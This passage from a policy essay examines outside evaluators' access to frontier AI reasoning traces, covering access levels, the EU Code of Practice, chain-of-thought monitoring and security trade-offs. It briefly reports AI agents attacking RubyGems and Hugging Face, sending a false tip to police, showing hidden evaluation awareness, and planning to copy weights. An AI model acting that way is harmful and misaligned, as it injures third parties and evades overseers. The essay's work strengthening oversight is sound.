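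Providers need to know what an evaluator could do with the access they grant. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) examined this question in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for RUSI, a British defense and security think tank, with support from Google. They drew on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts.

Three access levels, AL1 to AL3, describe what an evaluator can see and change. (Brundage's similarly named levels describe how much confidence an audit provides.) AL1 covers final outputs and refusal patterns. AL2 adds raw chain of thought, output token probabilities and some ability to fine-tune the model. AL3 adds full access to the weights, activations and training data. An evaluator with AL2 access could therefore read raw traces without receiving the model's weights.

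Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of model theft as medium for access to a model's outputs and high for read access to its internals. They base these ratings mostly on expert judgment and published incidents, and call them indicative. They also put final answers, summaries and raw traces in the same category, so the ratings don't show how much risk raw traces add. The distillation experiments by OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that raw traces add some risk, at least in bulk.

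Many of the recommended safeguards suit a study of traces well. They include environments that prevent export, access limited to one evaluation, credentials that expire automatically, staff screening, and contracts that forbid collecting data for distillation.

Apollo Research adds a rule of parity, under which outside evaluators should get access equivalent to what the company's own safety team used in its evaluation, unless the company can show that they don't need it. Unlike a fixed list, this rule keeps up with new methods and requires the company to justify a refusal. In a recent example Apollo gives, Anthropic used a new technique for turning activations into text and found signs of evaluation awareness 16% of the time in cases where the model had never written about it. Outsiders with only the raw traces would have missed all of these signs.

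Under parity, a company that never examines its own traces would owe outsiders nothing, so a minimum such as Apollo's, which starts with raw traces, is also needed.

Access also matters for assigning responsibility when something goes wrong. In *Suspicious Minds*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that companies should not make AI more capable in ways that reduce scrutiny. The incidents they mention from that year include an attack by OpenAI agents on the software service RubyGems in May, which independent researchers discovered only recently, and a false tip that Anthropic's agents sent to a real police department.

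An outsider may be able to tell from server records that an agent sent a false tip, but would need more evidence to determine whether it misunderstood its instructions, believed the police were simulated, or knew the tip would mislead real people. Raw traces would help, although Anthropic's withdrawn explanation of its own incidents is a reason not to rely on them alone. Investigators may also need to rerun the model. A useful accountability rule would therefore require companies to keep both the sealed traces and the model for a fixed period after an incident.

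### The European Code of Practice

The European Union has gone furthest toward writing access to reasoning into official rules. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, describes the Code, published in July 2025, as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies may also show compliance in other ways. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's powers to enforce the underlying rules were due to begin on 2 August 2026, and they include requesting information and access to models.

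ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organization, reports that the Code includes transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning among the measures a company can use to reduce serious risks. Future of Life Institute (2025) reads the Code as requiring companies to give independent evaluators adequate access to their models, for example to their chains of thought. The requirement doesn't apply to models comparable to one already shown to be safe, or to companies that can't find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts.

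Apollo thinks the list that includes chain of thought applies to in-house evaluators, and it wants governments to clarify what outside evaluators should get. The Future of Life Institute thinks the list covers outside evaluators too, which fits the text better because the section on external evaluators refers back to the list. But the list applies only "as appropriate", which gives companies a good deal of discretion. It also doesn't specify raw traces, so a company might offer summaries and argue that it had complied.

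The Code also forbids companies from undermining outside evaluations by storing or analyzing evaluators' test inputs and outputs without permission. This rule could conflict with Hurel and colleagues' advice to log and review evaluators' sessions. If a company can read the logs, it can learn the test questions and train its next model to answer them. One solution would be to log only how much material an evaluator opened or tried to export, and have an independent party hold the session's contents.

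None of this gives the public or most academics access to traces. The Code covers evaluations of the most capable models for serious risks, so an academic studying how Gemini handles legal questions would gain nothing from it directly. Such researchers would benefit much more from published error rates for summarizers, which the Code doesn't require.

### Whether strict standards would suppress early warnings

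A researcher who finds an alarming passage in a summary may worry that waiting for complete evidence would make a warning come too late. OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack gives some support to this worry. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes the company as saying that its current chain-of-thought monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The system was not running at the time, so the claim is hypothetical, but it is plausible given how openly the agents wrote about their plans.

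Raising an alarm requires much less evidence than publishing a conclusion. If checking an alarm takes one hour and missing a real attack leads to 1,000 hours of repair, checking is worthwhile whenever the chance of an attack is above one in 1,000. A mention of an attack in a summary could easily meet that threshold while falling far short of proving what the model intended.

Licensing statements restrict the wording of a claim but don't require anyone to wait before publishing. A researcher can announce on the first day that a summary contained a plan to copy the model's weights, give the prompt, and ask the provider to check the trace. To announce that the model tried to escape, the researcher would need evidence of what the model did.

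Korbak and colleagues point out that every known method of overseeing AI misses some misbehavior, and they recommend using chain-of-thought monitoring alongside other methods. Li and colleagues agree that incomplete traces can be useful, as long as reports of a successful monitor include the test conditions. A monitor that catches half of all attacks is worth having, provided that nobody treats the absence of an alert as proof of safety.

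Strict standards could still be unfair to outsiders. A provider that withholds traces could dismiss every critic for making claims that the available evidence doesn't fully support. Authors should therefore distinguish links in their argument that they chose not to test from those they couldn't test because the provider held the evidence. Providers should meet the same standard. A company that says its model showed no deceptive reasoning should state how many traces it examined, which monitor it used, and how often that monitor caught planted examples.

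### Security and competition

Providers are right that giving outsiders access carries risks, and vetting does not remove them. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the complete model soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues cite this as an example of accidental exposure. Leaked traces are less dangerous than a leaked model, but they can contain customers' private data, working instructions for a cyberattack, or details of how a company trains its models.

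The risk of disclosure depends on what the company discloses and to whom. Letting an auditor read 1,000 traces in a closed environment is much less risky than publishing them all, and the company can reduce the risk further by removing personal data and choosing test prompts without dangerous content. Disclosing only how often the summarizer omits or invents content is even safer.

Competition could still discourage a company from publishing those rates voluntarily. If one provider reported that its summaries omit 40% of expressed doubts and its rivals published nothing, customers might think its summaries were the worst because it had published the only figure. Requiring every provider to publish the rates would remove that disadvantage, as long as they all had to measure the same kinds of content in the same way.

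Security requirements can also favor large evaluators. A government institute can manage staff screening, secure rooms and legal review, but these may be too expensive for a university group with two researchers. Providers could reduce this problem with a shared facility where approved researchers submit a question and a scoring program and receive only the resulting counts. Those researchers couldn't notice anything they hadn't thought to look for, so some people would still need permission to read the traces themselves.
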